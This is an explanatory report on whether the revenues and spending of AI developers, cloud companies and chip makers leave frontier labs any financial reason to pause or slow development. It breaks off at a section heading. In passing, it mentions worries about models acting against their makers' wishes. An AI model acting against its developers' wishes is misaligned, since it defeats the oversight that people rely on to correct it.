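# Does the money in AI leave developers any reason to halt or slow development?

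## What does the claim say, and what would make it true?

A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. The best known of these developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google, which makes Gemini. Developers train large models on text and other data, sell access to them, and spend much of the money they earn and raise on training more capable ones. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of capability reached so far.

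Some of the people who build frontier models think the models are improving too fast for anyone to make them safe. They worry about models that act against their makers' wishes, about criminals who use AI to design weapons or break into computers, and about workers who lose their jobs faster than they can find new ones. Slowing down or stopping is an obvious response, but a common objection is that the money rules it out. Roughly, the argument is that a few companies take most of the revenue from advanced AI and also set the pace, so they have no reason to stop or slow down, even after they have built a system that does the job they set out to automate.

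That is really five claims linked together:

1. AI is worth a great deal of money.
2. A few companies capture much of that worth.
3. Those companies decide how fast frontier models improve.
4. Slowing down would cost them more than it saved them.
5. Nobody else compels them to slow down.

The claim depends mostly on how the costs of delay compare with the savings. The size of the market and the share that a few companies keep matter mainly because they suggest that delay is expensive. They are imperfect evidence, since a company with a large, secure income might lose little money in a slow year. Control over the pace also matters, because if the supply of chips or a foreign government's plans set the speed of progress, a developer's motives would make little difference to it. Even a company with every financial reason to continue will stop if a law forbids it to go on and the law is enforced.

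Taken literally, the claim that developers have "no reason" to halt or slow development is too strong. A developer that finds its new model leaking customers' data has a financial reason to hold the model back. A better claim to test is that the reasons to wait are usually weaker than the reasons to go on.

### Who makes the claim, and who rejects it

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, is one of the people who have argued most openly that money makes restraint hard. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 essay on the dangers of AI, he gives three arguments that bear on the claim.

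Amodei expects the commercial race between AI companies to intensify and to make it harder and harder to concentrate on the risk of models acting on their own, although he grants that research on steering models has some commercial benefit. He concludes that only legislation can solve this. He also argues that if one company does not build powerful AI, others will do so nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going. He therefore calls stopping, or even substantially slowing, "fundamentally untenable". His last argument is political. With trillions of dollars a year at stake, he writes, it is hard to get even the simplest safety measures adopted, and AI is "such a glittering prize" that it is very difficult for civilization to restrain it at all.

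The political argument is about governments, so it supports the claim that nobody forces developers to slow down, but it doesn't show what a developer would lose by slowing down. Amodei does see reason for caution. He writes that a credible risk is enough for Anthropic to accept "quite significant costs", and he sees a path to a "slight moderation" of the pace if democracies deny chips to their rivals and use the resulting lead to build more carefully.

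Amodei puts the value of all the world's labor at $60 trillion a year. A company that supplied labor at 20% of the human cost and held 25% of the market would take in $60 trillion × 0.20 × 0.25 = $3 trillion a year. He imagines AI companies, chip companies and perhaps the makers of applications earning about that much, with a combined value of some $30 trillion and personal fortunes in the trillions. This scenario assumes AI that is better than people at nearly everything, and the $3 trillion is revenue, not profit. Customers would pay $3 trillion for work that used to cost $15 trillion, so they would keep four-fifths of the value, at least at first.

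Amodei has an interest in all this. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, calls the essay as much a marketing message as a prophecy, without suggesting that Amodei is insincere. Kahn's reason is that Anthropic's safety work has also made its models more reliable and easier to control, which business customers like. This complicates the claim, because it means some caution pays for itself. But a company can build carefully without delaying its models, and the customers Kahn describes were paying for reliability.

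Others in the industry also make the argument from competition. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 petition signed by 1,171 employees of frontier developers, describes "intense competitive pressure" against slowing alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares the developers' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side presses on although both would be safer holding back.

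People who reject the claim reject different parts of it. The writer Ed Zitron doubts how much money there is in AI, and *AI Is Slowing Down* (Zitron, 2026) points readers to his analyses of an "AI bubble". If he is right about the bubble, developers stand to earn much less than Amodei supposes. They still might not feel free to slow down, because companies that have borrowed and built in expectation of huge sales may be the least able to tell their investors to wait.

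Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has followed the industry closely, disputes that the race is inevitable. Writing as thezvi in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, he objects that Amodei affirms a commitment to racing and rules out doing very much about it by asserting that others will go ahead regardless. The objection has some merit, because Amodei's own essay criticizes pessimists about AI for mistaking "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof. His case that slowing is untenable is also an argument about high-level incentives, and it too needs evidence about what companies and governments do when someone proposes to wait. Mowshowitz still thinks money does harm, and he blames the political backlash against AI safety mainly on a coordinated effort by "power and economic interests".

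Whether anyone could force developers to slow down depends only partly on money. Amodei's essay supports two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which push large developers to be open about their risks but let them set the pace of development. In a later essay, from June 2026, Amodei compared politics in the age of AI to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who takes a whole day to greet another tree. If legislatures are that slow, developers would be free to keep going even if there were little money in AI.

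### Two meanings of "concentrated"

People who say the money in AI is concentrated may mean that a few companies receive most of the revenue, or that a few people receive most of the gains while everyone bears the risks. The two often occur together, but one can give a developer a reason to slow down while the other gives it a reason not to.

Suppose that a developer could delay a new model for several months, and that the delay would reduce the chance of a $500 billion accident by one percentage point. The expected saving is 1% of $500 billion, or $5 billion. If waiting would cost the developer $1 billion in lost profit, it would wait if it had to pay for all the damage. But it would probably pay for only part of it, because many victims could never prove their case and a bankrupt company couldn't pay them. If it would pay a tenth, its own expected saving is $0.5 billion, less than the profit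 it would lose by waiting, so it releases the model. Economists call the other $4.5 billion an external cost, meaning harm that a company's decision causes to people outside the company.

Perhaps $0.8 billion of the $1 billion cost of waiting is profit from customers who would leave for a rival's newer model. A developer without rivals would keep those customers, so waiting would cost it only $0.2 billion, and a saving of $0.5 billion would be reason enough to wait. The risk to the public and the developer's one-tenth share of it are the same as before, but concentrating the revenue in one company has tipped the decision toward caution. By the same logic, a government that broke up a dominant developer would spread the revenue more widely and might make waiting more expensive for each successor.

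This does not make monopoly safe. If the developer bore a hundredth of the damage instead of a tenth, its saving would be $0.05 billion and it would go ahead with or without rivals. Great wealth can also buy freedom from regulation. Amodei worries that wealth could become so concentrated that a small group effectively controls government policy. He argues that spending on data centers, the buildings that house AI computers, already ties the political interests of the US government to the financial interests of large technology companies. Concentrating revenue in a few companies may therefore mean that each would lose less money by waiting, but also that governments would find it harder to force them to wait.

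Many people besides a few founders share in the gains. AFP's *Slow the AI race?* (2026) described optimism about AI as the primary driver of stock market gains over the year to September 2026. According to Axios, roughly 40% of the stock market depends on expectations about AI, and a record third of American wealth is in shares. Ordinary savers who hold those shares would lose money in a slowdown. The claim that "a few people hold the gains" is therefore less accurate than it sounds, but this wider ownership hardly helps the case for restraint, because it gives many voters a financial interest in keeping up the pace of development.

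### Halting, slowing and delaying

Halting means no longer building more capable models, though a developer that halts can still sell the ones it has. Slowing means building more capable models at a lower rate. Delaying means putting off a single training run or release. People use "pause" for all three, which causes a lot of confusion.

A developer that pauses once falls behind by a fixed amount, while one that slows down for good or halts keeps falling further behind. Suppose two equally capable developers each improve their models by ten points a year on some scale. If one stands still for six months and then resumes its old pace, it is five points behind after one year and still five behind after three. If it works at half speed instead, it is five points behind after one year and fifteen after three. If it halts, it is ten points behind after one year and thirty after three. The real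 figures would be messier, and putting off a single training run sets a developer back less than standing still, because research continues in the meantime. But a year's experience of a delay is a poor guide to the effects of a lasting slowdown, because in this example both leave the developer equally far behind at the end of that year.

A developer that accepts a delay has shown that it will bear a loss with a known limit, but it may never accept a halt, because the loss from a halt grows every month. A developer that refuses to halt may still be willing to delay. By September 2026, for example, Amodei was calling for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) while still ruling out a halt.

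The most famous early proposal was for a fixed-length delay. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that called on all developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but the companies carried on. Max Tegmark, who organized the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that a "race to the bottom" had kept executives from halting their work.

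### Where the money goes

Money from AI passes along a chain. Users pay a developer for a subscription or for each use of a model. The developer pays a cloud company, such as Microsoft or Amazon, for the computing capacity to train models and run them for users. The cloud company buys processors for its data centers from a chip maker, above all Nvidia. Some companies fill several of these roles. Google, for example, designs chips, rents out computers, trains Gemini and sells it to the public. Because one company's revenue is the next one's cost, adding up everybody's revenue counts the same dollar several times. The companies' interests also differ. A chip maker profits when developers build, even if the developers never make money. At a San Francisco conference in September 2026, Amodei repeated his call for slower development. Nvidia's chief executive argued against it, advising "Run as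 fast as you can" (quoted from The Guardian in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development*, 2026).

Four financial terms are easy to mix up. Revenue is what a company earns from its customers over a period. Profit is what remains of revenue after costs. A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Capital expenditure is spending on things that last for years, which in AI are mostly data centers and chips.

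An imaginary developer sells $100 million of AI services in January, and its monthly sales grow by $10 million each month, reaching $210 million in December. Its revenue for the year is $1.86 billion. Its run rate in December, which is that month's revenue multiplied by 12, is $2.52 billion. That is more than a third higher, although the company has never earned that much in a year. It spends $1.5 billion on wages, electricity and rented computers. In January it also bought $2 billion of chips and buildings, which it expects to last five years, so its accountants count $400 million of that as an expense each year. It therefore reports a loss of $40 million. Yet the company paid out $1.64 billion more than it took in, and investors or lenders had to supply the difference. A reporter could truthfully describe it as a $2.5 billion business, as a company close to breaking even, or as one that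 used up $1.6 billion in cash.

The example also shows why the cost of slowing down is hard to guess from headlines. If this developer stopped training new models and its sales held at December's level, it would take in $2.52 billion the next year with no training costs, and it might well make its first profit. If its customers instead left for a rival with a better model, it would have less revenue to cover the same $400 million yearly charge for the chips and buildings.

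## How much do chip makers and cloud companies earn from AI?

### Chip makers

Nvidia makes more money from AI than any other supplier. In the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, it took in $115.8 billion, about twice as much as a year before, and $107.6 billion of that came from data centers. Its gross margin was 74.8%, so a product sold for $100 cost about $25 to make and deliver. Research, wages and other running costs came to $9.2 billion. Net income was $65.3 billion, or 56 cents per dollar of sales. Nvidia expected to take in about $130 billion in the following quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

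Data-center revenue is close to AI revenue, though some customers use the same products for scientific simulations and other work. The buyers include cloud companies, developers with their own data centers, and governments that want computing capacity at home. Herrera (2026) reported in *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* that four of the buyers, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta (Facebook's parent), expected their capital expenditure to total more than $700 billion in 2026, mostly on data centers. Only part of that goes to Nvidia, because data centers also need land, buildings, memory and power equipment, and some of these companies design AI chips themselves.

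Nvidia designs its chips but pays Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to make them. TSMC also makes many of the chips that compete with Nvidia's, including those Google designs with help from Broadcom. If developers moved from Nvidia's chips to Google's, Nvidia would lose sales and Broadcom would gain them, while TSMC would earn money either way. All three would lose sales if developers and cloud companies stopped adding computing capacity.

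Amazon is becoming a chip maker too. By the summer of 2026, its chip business had a run rate of more than $25 billion. Customers use the chips through Amazon's cloud, but the company plans to offer its Trainium AI chips outside that cloud from late 2027.

### Cloud companies

The largest cloud companies are Amazon (Amazon Web Services, or AWS), Microsoft (Azure) and Google (Google Cloud). Each has a backlog, which is revenue that customers have contracted to pay but the company has not yet earned. The revenue figures for the quarter that ended on September 30, 2026 come from Amazon (2026) and two Xinhua reports, *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026) and *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Microsoft's backlog comes from its *FY27 Q1*. The other two backlogs come from Chinese reports, Amazon's from 鲍 (2026), *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*,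 and Google's from 王 (2026), *谷歌Gemini 4 Carbon深夜屠榜！新季度云收入大涨103%，订单堆到3.7万亿*.

| Cloud business | Revenue in the quarter | Growth over a year | Backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | $46.0 billion | 39% | $578 billion |
| Azure | $33.2 billion | 48% | $677 billion (all of Microsoft's commercial products) |
| Google Cloud | $30.7 billion | 103% | 3.7 trillion yuan, or somewhat over $500 billion |

The three businesses took in $109.9 billion, about as much as Nvidia's data center revenue in its latest quarter, but they kept less of it as profit. AWS had operating income of $17.8 billion and Google Cloud $11.1 billion, a total of $28.9 billion, compared with Nvidia's $77.5 billion. These are still good businesses. Google Cloud's operating income was up from $3.6 billion a year earlier, and it was 36% of revenue in the latest quarter.

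All the revenue in the table comes from cloud services, and much of it has nothing to do with AI. Cloud companies also rent out the computers that run shops' websites, store hospitals' records and process payrolls. Google Cloud sells email and office software to businesses as well. Microsoft often quotes a larger number, $63.9 billion for "Microsoft Cloud", but that includes subscriptions to Microsoft 365, which contains Word and Excel.

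Microsoft and Amazon have each published a run rate for AI alone, but both figures are several months old. Microsoft's AI business had a run rate of $37 billion at the end of March 2026, and Microsoft did not update the figure in July, according to 界面's *微软最新披露显示其AI业务收入主要来自OpenAI* (2026). AWS's AI business had passed a run rate of $25 billion by the summer, when AWS as a whole had a run rate of about $169 billion. AI therefore made up only about 15% of Amazon's cloud revenue, even though it was the reason for most of Amazon's new spending. The real share is probably higher, because AI customers also pay for ordinary storage and computing.

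Together the two figures come to $62 billion a year, and Nvidia's data-center business takes in more than that every two months. This is partly because Nvidia has many other customers. Cloud companies also pay for chips upfront and earn the money back over several years. They use many of their chips for their own products, such as Google's search engine, and that use doesn't appear in cloud revenue.

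### How much depends on OpenAI and Anthropic?

OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter to September 30, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue, according to Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*. That was more than Microsoft made from its Xbox business or from search and advertising. It was also up steeply from the previous fiscal year, when OpenAI brought in $24.1 billion, or about $6 billion a quarter. These sums include a share of OpenAI's sales as well as rent for computers, according to Prior (2026), in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*.

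About 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue came from OpenAI, according to an estimate reported by Corden (2026) in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*. Dividing the $24.1 billion by the $37 billion run rate gives a similar share, 65%. But a growing business usually earns less in a year than its run rate, so the true share for that year was probably higher.

Microsoft's backlog also depends heavily on developers. OpenAI plans to buy an additional $250 billion of Azure services, according to 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026), and Anthropic has promised Microsoft at least $44.9 billion by May 2033. If all of that were still in the $677 billion backlog, the two developers would account for 44% of it. The real share is probably somewhat lower, because OpenAI has already used and paid for some of what it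 promised to buy.

Amazon and Alphabet are harder to judge. According to Herrera, Anthropic has committed at least $389.9 billion to its suppliers, which leaves $345 billion for companies other than Microsoft, including Amazon, Alphabet and SpaceXAI, the AI company that makes the Grok models. Even if Amazon and Alphabet received all of the $345 billion, that would be a little under a third of their combined backlog of roughly $1.1 trillion. OpenAI's commitments would increase that share, since Amazon lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the customers that have promised to use its chips on a very large scale for several years. Oracle, a smaller cloud company, has also signed very large contracts with OpenAI, and it has more to lose if OpenAI cannot pay because it has fewer other customers.

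A backlog is therefore less secure than it looks. Microsoft can hold OpenAI to its contract only if OpenAI has the money, which comes from users and investors. On June 30, 2026, OpenAI owed Microsoft $6.0 billion for what Microsoft had already supplied, about as much as it had brought in during an average quarter of that fiscal year. Companies routinely let large customers pay later, so this debt is not a sign of trouble, but it means that if a developer ran short of money, its cloud company would soon be in difficulty too.

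### What the cloud companies are spending

Amazon expected its capital expenditure to rise from $128 billion in 2025 to $220 billion in 2026 (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). The total includes robots and satellites as well as data centers. Amazon had planned to spend $200 billion, and Fortune (2026) attributed the extra $20 billion to the price of memory, so some of the growth in spending buys no extra capacity. Amazon expects to spend "significantly" more in 2027.

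Alphabet's capital expenditure was heading for about $200 billion in 2026, according to *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026). Gerut also gives $300 billion for 2027, although that may be an analysts' forecast rather than Alphabet's own plan. Microsoft expected to spend about $175 billion in calendar 2026, and Meta as much as $145 billion. Meta uses its data centers mainly for its own products, so it has no large cloud business to offset the cost.

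In the quarter to September 30, Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft spent a combined $172.5 billion, or $1.57 for each dollar of revenue at AWS, Google Cloud and Azure. The gap is much wider if we count only AI revenue. Microsoft's capital expenditure for 2026 was nearly five times its annualized AI revenue in March, and Amazon's was nearly nine times its annualized AI revenue in the summer.

The equipment lasts for years, so these ratios make the spending look more reckless than it is. If Amazon's $220 billion of purchases lasted five years on average, they would cost it $44 billion a year, plus electricity and staff. Its AI run rate of $25 billion was at least doubling every year, so it could pass $50 billion by the summer of 2027, but by then Amazon will have bought much more equipment. The spending makes sense if revenue keeps growing at about its present rate for several years. Amazon's chief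 executive, Andy Jassy, expects AWS as a whole to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028.

In the meantime, Amazon and Alphabet are spending more on capital expenditure than their operations bring in. Free cash flow is the cash from a company's operations minus its capital expenditure. Amazon's was minus $42.4 billion over the year to September 30, compared with plus $14.8 billion a year earlier. Alphabet's was minus $9.1 billion in the latest quarter, and the company raised $84.8 billion in June by selling new shares. Microsoft's chief financial officer said in July that she expected its free cash flow to stay positive through the fiscal year that ends in June 2027.

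A cloud company that wanted to stop building could not do so immediately, because some of its future spending is already hard to avoid. According to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026), Alphabet's latest quarterly filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments that stretch past 2031. That is more than five times what the company expected to spend on buildings and equipment in all of 2026.

### Which suppliers would a halt hurt?

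A chip maker sells a chip once, while a cloud company charges for its use for years. This makes chip makers much more sensitive to a slowdown. For example, a cloud company might have a million chips and plan to buy 500,000 more this year, partly for developers who want to train larger models. If the developers halt training, the company might need only 100,000 more. Its capacity would still grow by 10%, and its revenue would probably grow too, but the chip maker's sales to it would be 80% lower than planned.

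Sales of equipment depend on how fast demand is growing, so they can collapse when growth merely slows. Economists call this the accelerator effect. In practice, chip sales would fall more gently, because cloud companies also have to replace old chips and orders take months to fill. Delaying one training run by a few weeks would hardly affect Nvidia, but a lasting halt in development could cost it much of its revenue, even if people went on using AI as much as they do now.

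The same halt would save the cloud companies a lot of money. Amazon's operations brought in $168.3 billion of cash over the year to September 30. If its capital expenditure had been only $128 billion, as in calendar 2025, it would have had roughly $40 billion left over instead of a shortfall of $42.4 billion. No cloud company wants to cut spending alone, because customers it had no capacity for would go to a competitor. But if training stopped everywhere, they could all build less without losing customers to each other. Most of the savings would come out of what chip makers and builders had expected to earn.

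Cloud companies would also have other uses for many of the computers. According to Fortune, Jassy told investors in July that Amazon would not have enough capacity to meet demand in 2026, and probably not in 2027 either. Suppose a cloud company uses 40% of its capacity for training and 60% for inference (running finished models for users), and has customers waiting for another 30%. If training stops, it can give three-quarters of the freed computers to the waiting customers, so its revenue falls by 10% instead of 40%. The real shares will differ, and some computers that suit training are less suited to inference. Long contracts would reduce the loss further. Anthropic, for example, has to pay Microsoft the $44.9 billion whether or not it uses the computers.

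Inference, or running finished models, is already a large and growing business, and the income from it would continue if no developer ever trained another model. In the quarter to September 30, Amazon's Bedrock service, which sells access to finished models, processed nearly 17 times as much text and other data as it had a year before. Microsoft increasingly charges customers by how much they use its AI products. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reported that the number of customers actively paying this way for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, grew by more than 75% in one quarter.

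A halt could still slow the growth of cloud revenue. People use AI more partly because the models keep improving, and Jassy's forecasts for AWS probably assume that this will continue. After a year or two without better models, the queue of waiting customers might disappear, and developers might sign smaller contracts when their old ones ran out. A long halt would therefore hurt cloud companies too, but later and less severely than it would hurt Nvidia.

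A cloud company also has much less reason than a developer to fear losing customers to a rival's model, and that fear is one of a developer's main reasons not to wait. If Anthropic held back a new model and its customers switched to OpenAI's, Anthropic would lose them, but Amazon would keep many of them because it sells both companies' models on Bedrock. Bedrock also offers models from the Chinese developers Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Jassy expects there to be six to eight evenly matched frontier models within two or three years, with most businesses using several of them, 鲍 reported. Amazon still benefits when Anthropic does well, because it owns a stake in the company. Amazon's second-quarter profit included $53.4 billion of income from outside its operations, mainly from that stake, according to Sapariya, Ambhore and Savla (2026).

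A fall in usage would hurt the cloud companies much more than a halt in training would. They have already bought the chips and buildings, and an idle data center costs almost as much to own as a busy one. If AWS lost a fifth of its quarterly revenue and could not cut its costs, its operating income would drop from $17.8 billion to $8.6 billion. In practice it would save some electricity, but it might also lose money on contracts with developers, who would have fewer users and less money to pay. Nvidia would lose sales too, because cloud companies with idle chips don't order more, but it would keep what it had already earned on delivered chips.

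Google and Microsoft are harder to classify because each has several roles. If Google alone stopped improving Gemini, it would lose less than a developer with nothing else to sell, because its cloud business could still serve other developers, such as Anthropic. But Google also has its search business to protect. Revenue from Google Search grew by 19% in the first quarter of 2026, 17% in the second and 12% in the third, and some investors fear that people will ask AI assistants the questions they used to type into a search engine. If they are right, stopping work on Gemini would put Google's largest source of income at risk along with its AI revenue. Microsoft is also developing its own models, but for now it earns much more from OpenAI's success than from competing with it.

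## How much do AI developers earn from assistants and business customers?

Developers pay cloud companies with money from investors and from two kinds of customer. Individuals subscribe to assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini or use free versions, sometimes with advertisements. Businesses buy subscriptions for their staff or pay for each use of a model, often to write software or to run agents, which are AI programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

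### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI gave its investors its third-quarter results in November 2026. Reporters obtained the figures, and Dina (2026) collected them in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Anthropic published its results in an amended *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which companies file in the United States before selling shares to the public.

| Quarter to September 30, 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
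|---|---|---|
| Revenue | about $10 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Growth over the previous quarter | nearly 50% | 47% |
| Compared with a year earlier | almost 3 times as much | 12 times as much |
| Adjusted operating result | loss of $10.9 billion | profit of $2.46 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | −109% | 15% |

"Adjusted" means that the companies left out some costs, above all the shares they pay their employees. At OpenAI those shares came to another $2.6 billion, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Including them, OpenAI lost about $13.5 billion, or $1.35 for every dollar of revenue, and its investors have to cover most of the gap. In all of 2025 it had revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, or $1.60 per dollar. Those figures come from accounts that Ed Zitron published and the Financial Times verified, according to Cape Fear Advisors'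 *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. So OpenAI is losing less on each dollar of sales, but its sales are growing so fast that its total loss keeps rising.

Anthropic is close to breaking even. It had an unadjusted operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. 财经网's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026) put its computing costs at about $9.9 billion, or 58% of revenue, and listed a $1.96 billion charge for matching employees' gifts to charity. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, even after counting staff pay in shares as an expense. Computing was unusually expensive because Anthropic bought some of it on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its multi-year deals. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that Anthropic expects cheaper long-term capacity to replace those purchases.

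The amended filing replaced Anthropic's earlier revenue figure of $16.8 billion with a higher one and also replaced its adjusted margin of 11%, but some reports still use the old numbers. Anthropic had given investors the $16.8 billion figure in October, as Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million on revenue of $16.3 billion. Its operations brought in $3.93 billion of cash, partly because of when customers paid and when it paid its suppliers, according to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*. In the second quarter, it made its first operating profit, $974 million. Its net loss for the half-year was much larger than its operating loss, at $80.7 billion, and $72.4 billion of that came from convertible notes and similar instruments. A convertible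 note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. If an investor lends $1 billion this way and the shares double in value, the note is worth about $2 billion, and accounting rules can make the company record a $1 billion loss even though it has paid out no money. Anthropic's losses on these instruments were so large because investors thought the company was worth more than before.

OpenAI also told investors that it had a run rate of about $50 billion at the end of September. Four times the quarter's revenue is $40 billion, so sales must have risen steeply during the quarter. Revenue of $2.5 billion in July, $3.3 billion in August and $4.2 billion in September would fit both figures. But the run rate was $20 billion below what OpenAI had told investors a month earlier, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). OpenAI was still giving the September figure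 in November, so it doesn't show whether sales kept growing in the autumn.

### Do the two companies count revenue the same way?

Anthropic and OpenAI both sell some of their models through cloud companies, which keep part of the price. Suppose a business pays Amazon $100 to use Claude and Amazon keeps $20. Anthropic counts the full $100 as revenue and the $20 as a selling cost. Futurum Group describes this method in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, and Cape Fear Advisors (*Anthropic, First Read*, 2026) found it in the filing itself. OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales, so it might report $80 for a similar sale. Either way, the developer has $80 left to pay for everything else.

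Anthropic's way of counting revenue makes it look bigger than it would under OpenAI's method, but this probably does not explain its lead. In the first half of the year, Anthropic spent $3.17 billion on sales, marketing and partnerships, about 19% of its revenue. Even if all of that went to cloud companies and the proportion stayed the same in the third quarter, OpenAI's method would reduce Anthropic's revenue for that quarter from $17 billion to about $13.7 billion, still well above OpenAI's $10 billion. Anthropic would also have a higher profit margin under OpenAI's method, because its profit would be the same but its revenue would be smaller.

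### Business customers

OpenAI's business sales doubled in the third quarter and its consumer sales rose by 20%, according to its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, whom 杨 (2026) quotes in *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元*. Total revenue rose from $6.7 billion to $10 billion, so those growth rates imply about $4.9 billion from businesses and $5.1 billion from consumers, which is consistent with Friar's statement that each now accounts for half. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in early November that businesses accounted for more than half, which could also be true if business sales have kept growing faster.

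Anthropic depends on businesses much more. Over the year to September 30, it earned $26.1 billion, or 74% of its revenue, from about 11,900 customers that each spent at least $100,000, according to the research firm Sacra. These customers spent about $2.2 million each on average, while the other 26% of revenue came from roughly 40 million smaller customers who averaged about $230. Many of the smaller customers are presumably individuals who subscribe to Claude, although 杨 writes that Anthropic has no consumer business.

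Customers who were already buying from Anthropic a year ago now spend about nine times as much. But they could cut back quickly, because customers who pay by use provided 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue, and much of its revenue has no long-term commitment. Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO* that the five largest customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue over nine months. Price competition is also starting to show. Nolan reported that lower prices and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, though it still grew by $5.4 billion overall.

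Anthropic also estimates that 5% to 7% of its $33.2 billion in revenue in those nine months, or between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion, came from customers who broke its usage policy or terms. If Anthropic shut out all of these customers, it would lose that revenue but save the computing they use. Caution can therefore cost a developer money even when it doesn't delay any model.

### What an assistant earns from each user

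ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, and more than 100 million people subscribe to it, so about one user in twelve pays. Alphabet said in October that its Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. The gap between the two audiences is probably wider than the gap between these figures, because a monthly count includes people who don't use the app every week. Google bundles its AI plans with online storage, so it is hard to tell how many people pay for Gemini itself.

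The standard price for an assistant has been about $20 a month since OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Plus in 2023. OpenAI later added a $200 plan for heavy users and a much cheaper plan, ChatGPT Go, first sold in India for less than $5. If OpenAI earned $5.1 billion from consumers in the third quarter, nearly all of it from 100 million subscribers, they paid an average of about $17 a month each. An average below $20 would make sense if many of the newer subscribers were on cheap plans.

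The same revenue comes to only about $17 a year for each of the 1.2 billion weekly users. Meta, which charges almost nobody and relies on advertising, sold $160.6 billion of advertising in 2024, or about $48 for each of the 3.35 billion daily users it had at the end of the year. Its operating profit that year was $69 billion. The comparison somewhat overstates Meta's advantage because its figure is for daily users, and ChatGPT would earn more than $17 for each daily user.

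Like Meta, OpenAI now sells ads. It started showing them in ChatGPT in February 2026, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had once called advertising a "last resort". By August, OpenAI put its annual run rate from ads at $1 billion. If ad sales had grown steadily from nothing at the start of February to that rate at the end of August, OpenAI would have earned only about $0.3 billion from ads in those seven months.

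OpenAI's $3 billion advertising run rate is an even weaker guide to a year's revenue, because it is based on a single day's sales of about $8.2 million. Advertisers spend more on some days than on others, especially before Christmas, and a company that publishes one day's figure is unlikely to choose a bad day. If ads brought in $8.2 million that day but $6 million on an average day, annual sales would be $2.2 billion. On the other hand, a young business may well grow enough to exceed its run rate. The figure is best read as a sign that OpenAI can sell about $8.2 million of ads in a day.

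Even the full $3 billion would be $2.50 a year for each weekly user, and OpenAI's investors can see how much room that leaves to grow. ChatGPT has about 1.1 billion users who don't pay. If OpenAI earned as much from each of them as Meta's $48 a year, it would take in $53 billion a year, more than its entire run rate in September. It may never earn that much, because many of its users live in countries where advertisers pay little. It would also keep less of each dollar than Meta does, because writing an answer takes far more computing than showing a photograph.

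Anthropic has never sold an ad, and its IPO filing contains no sign that it plans to (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*).

### Why Google and Meta can give assistants away

Google and Meta can profit from an assistant that brings in no money of its own. Google mainly needs to protect its search engine, which had revenue of about $198 billion in 2024. Suppose that a free assistant costs Google $10 billion a year to run, and that without it people would take a tenth of their searches to ChatGPT. The assistant would then protect almost $20 billion a year in revenue. Most of that is profit, because losing those searches would barely reduce the cost of running the search engine. The assistant would therefore cover its own cost even if nobody subscribed.

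Google also uses the underlying model to write the summaries that appear above many search results, where it can place ads, and it sells access to the model through its cloud. Google can spread the cost of training one model over all these businesses, while a developer that sells only an assistant has to recover the whole cost from its users.

Meta puts its assistant into WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook. When people ask it questions, they spend more time in apps that show them ads, and they reveal their interests. Since December 2025, Meta has used conversations with the assistant to choose ads and posts for people in most countries. A user who asks about hiking may see ads for boots, and Meta will report the revenue from those ads as ordinary advertising.

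This puts pressure on OpenAI, because people are less willing to pay $20 a month for something that Google and Meta offer free.

### Present profit and expected profit

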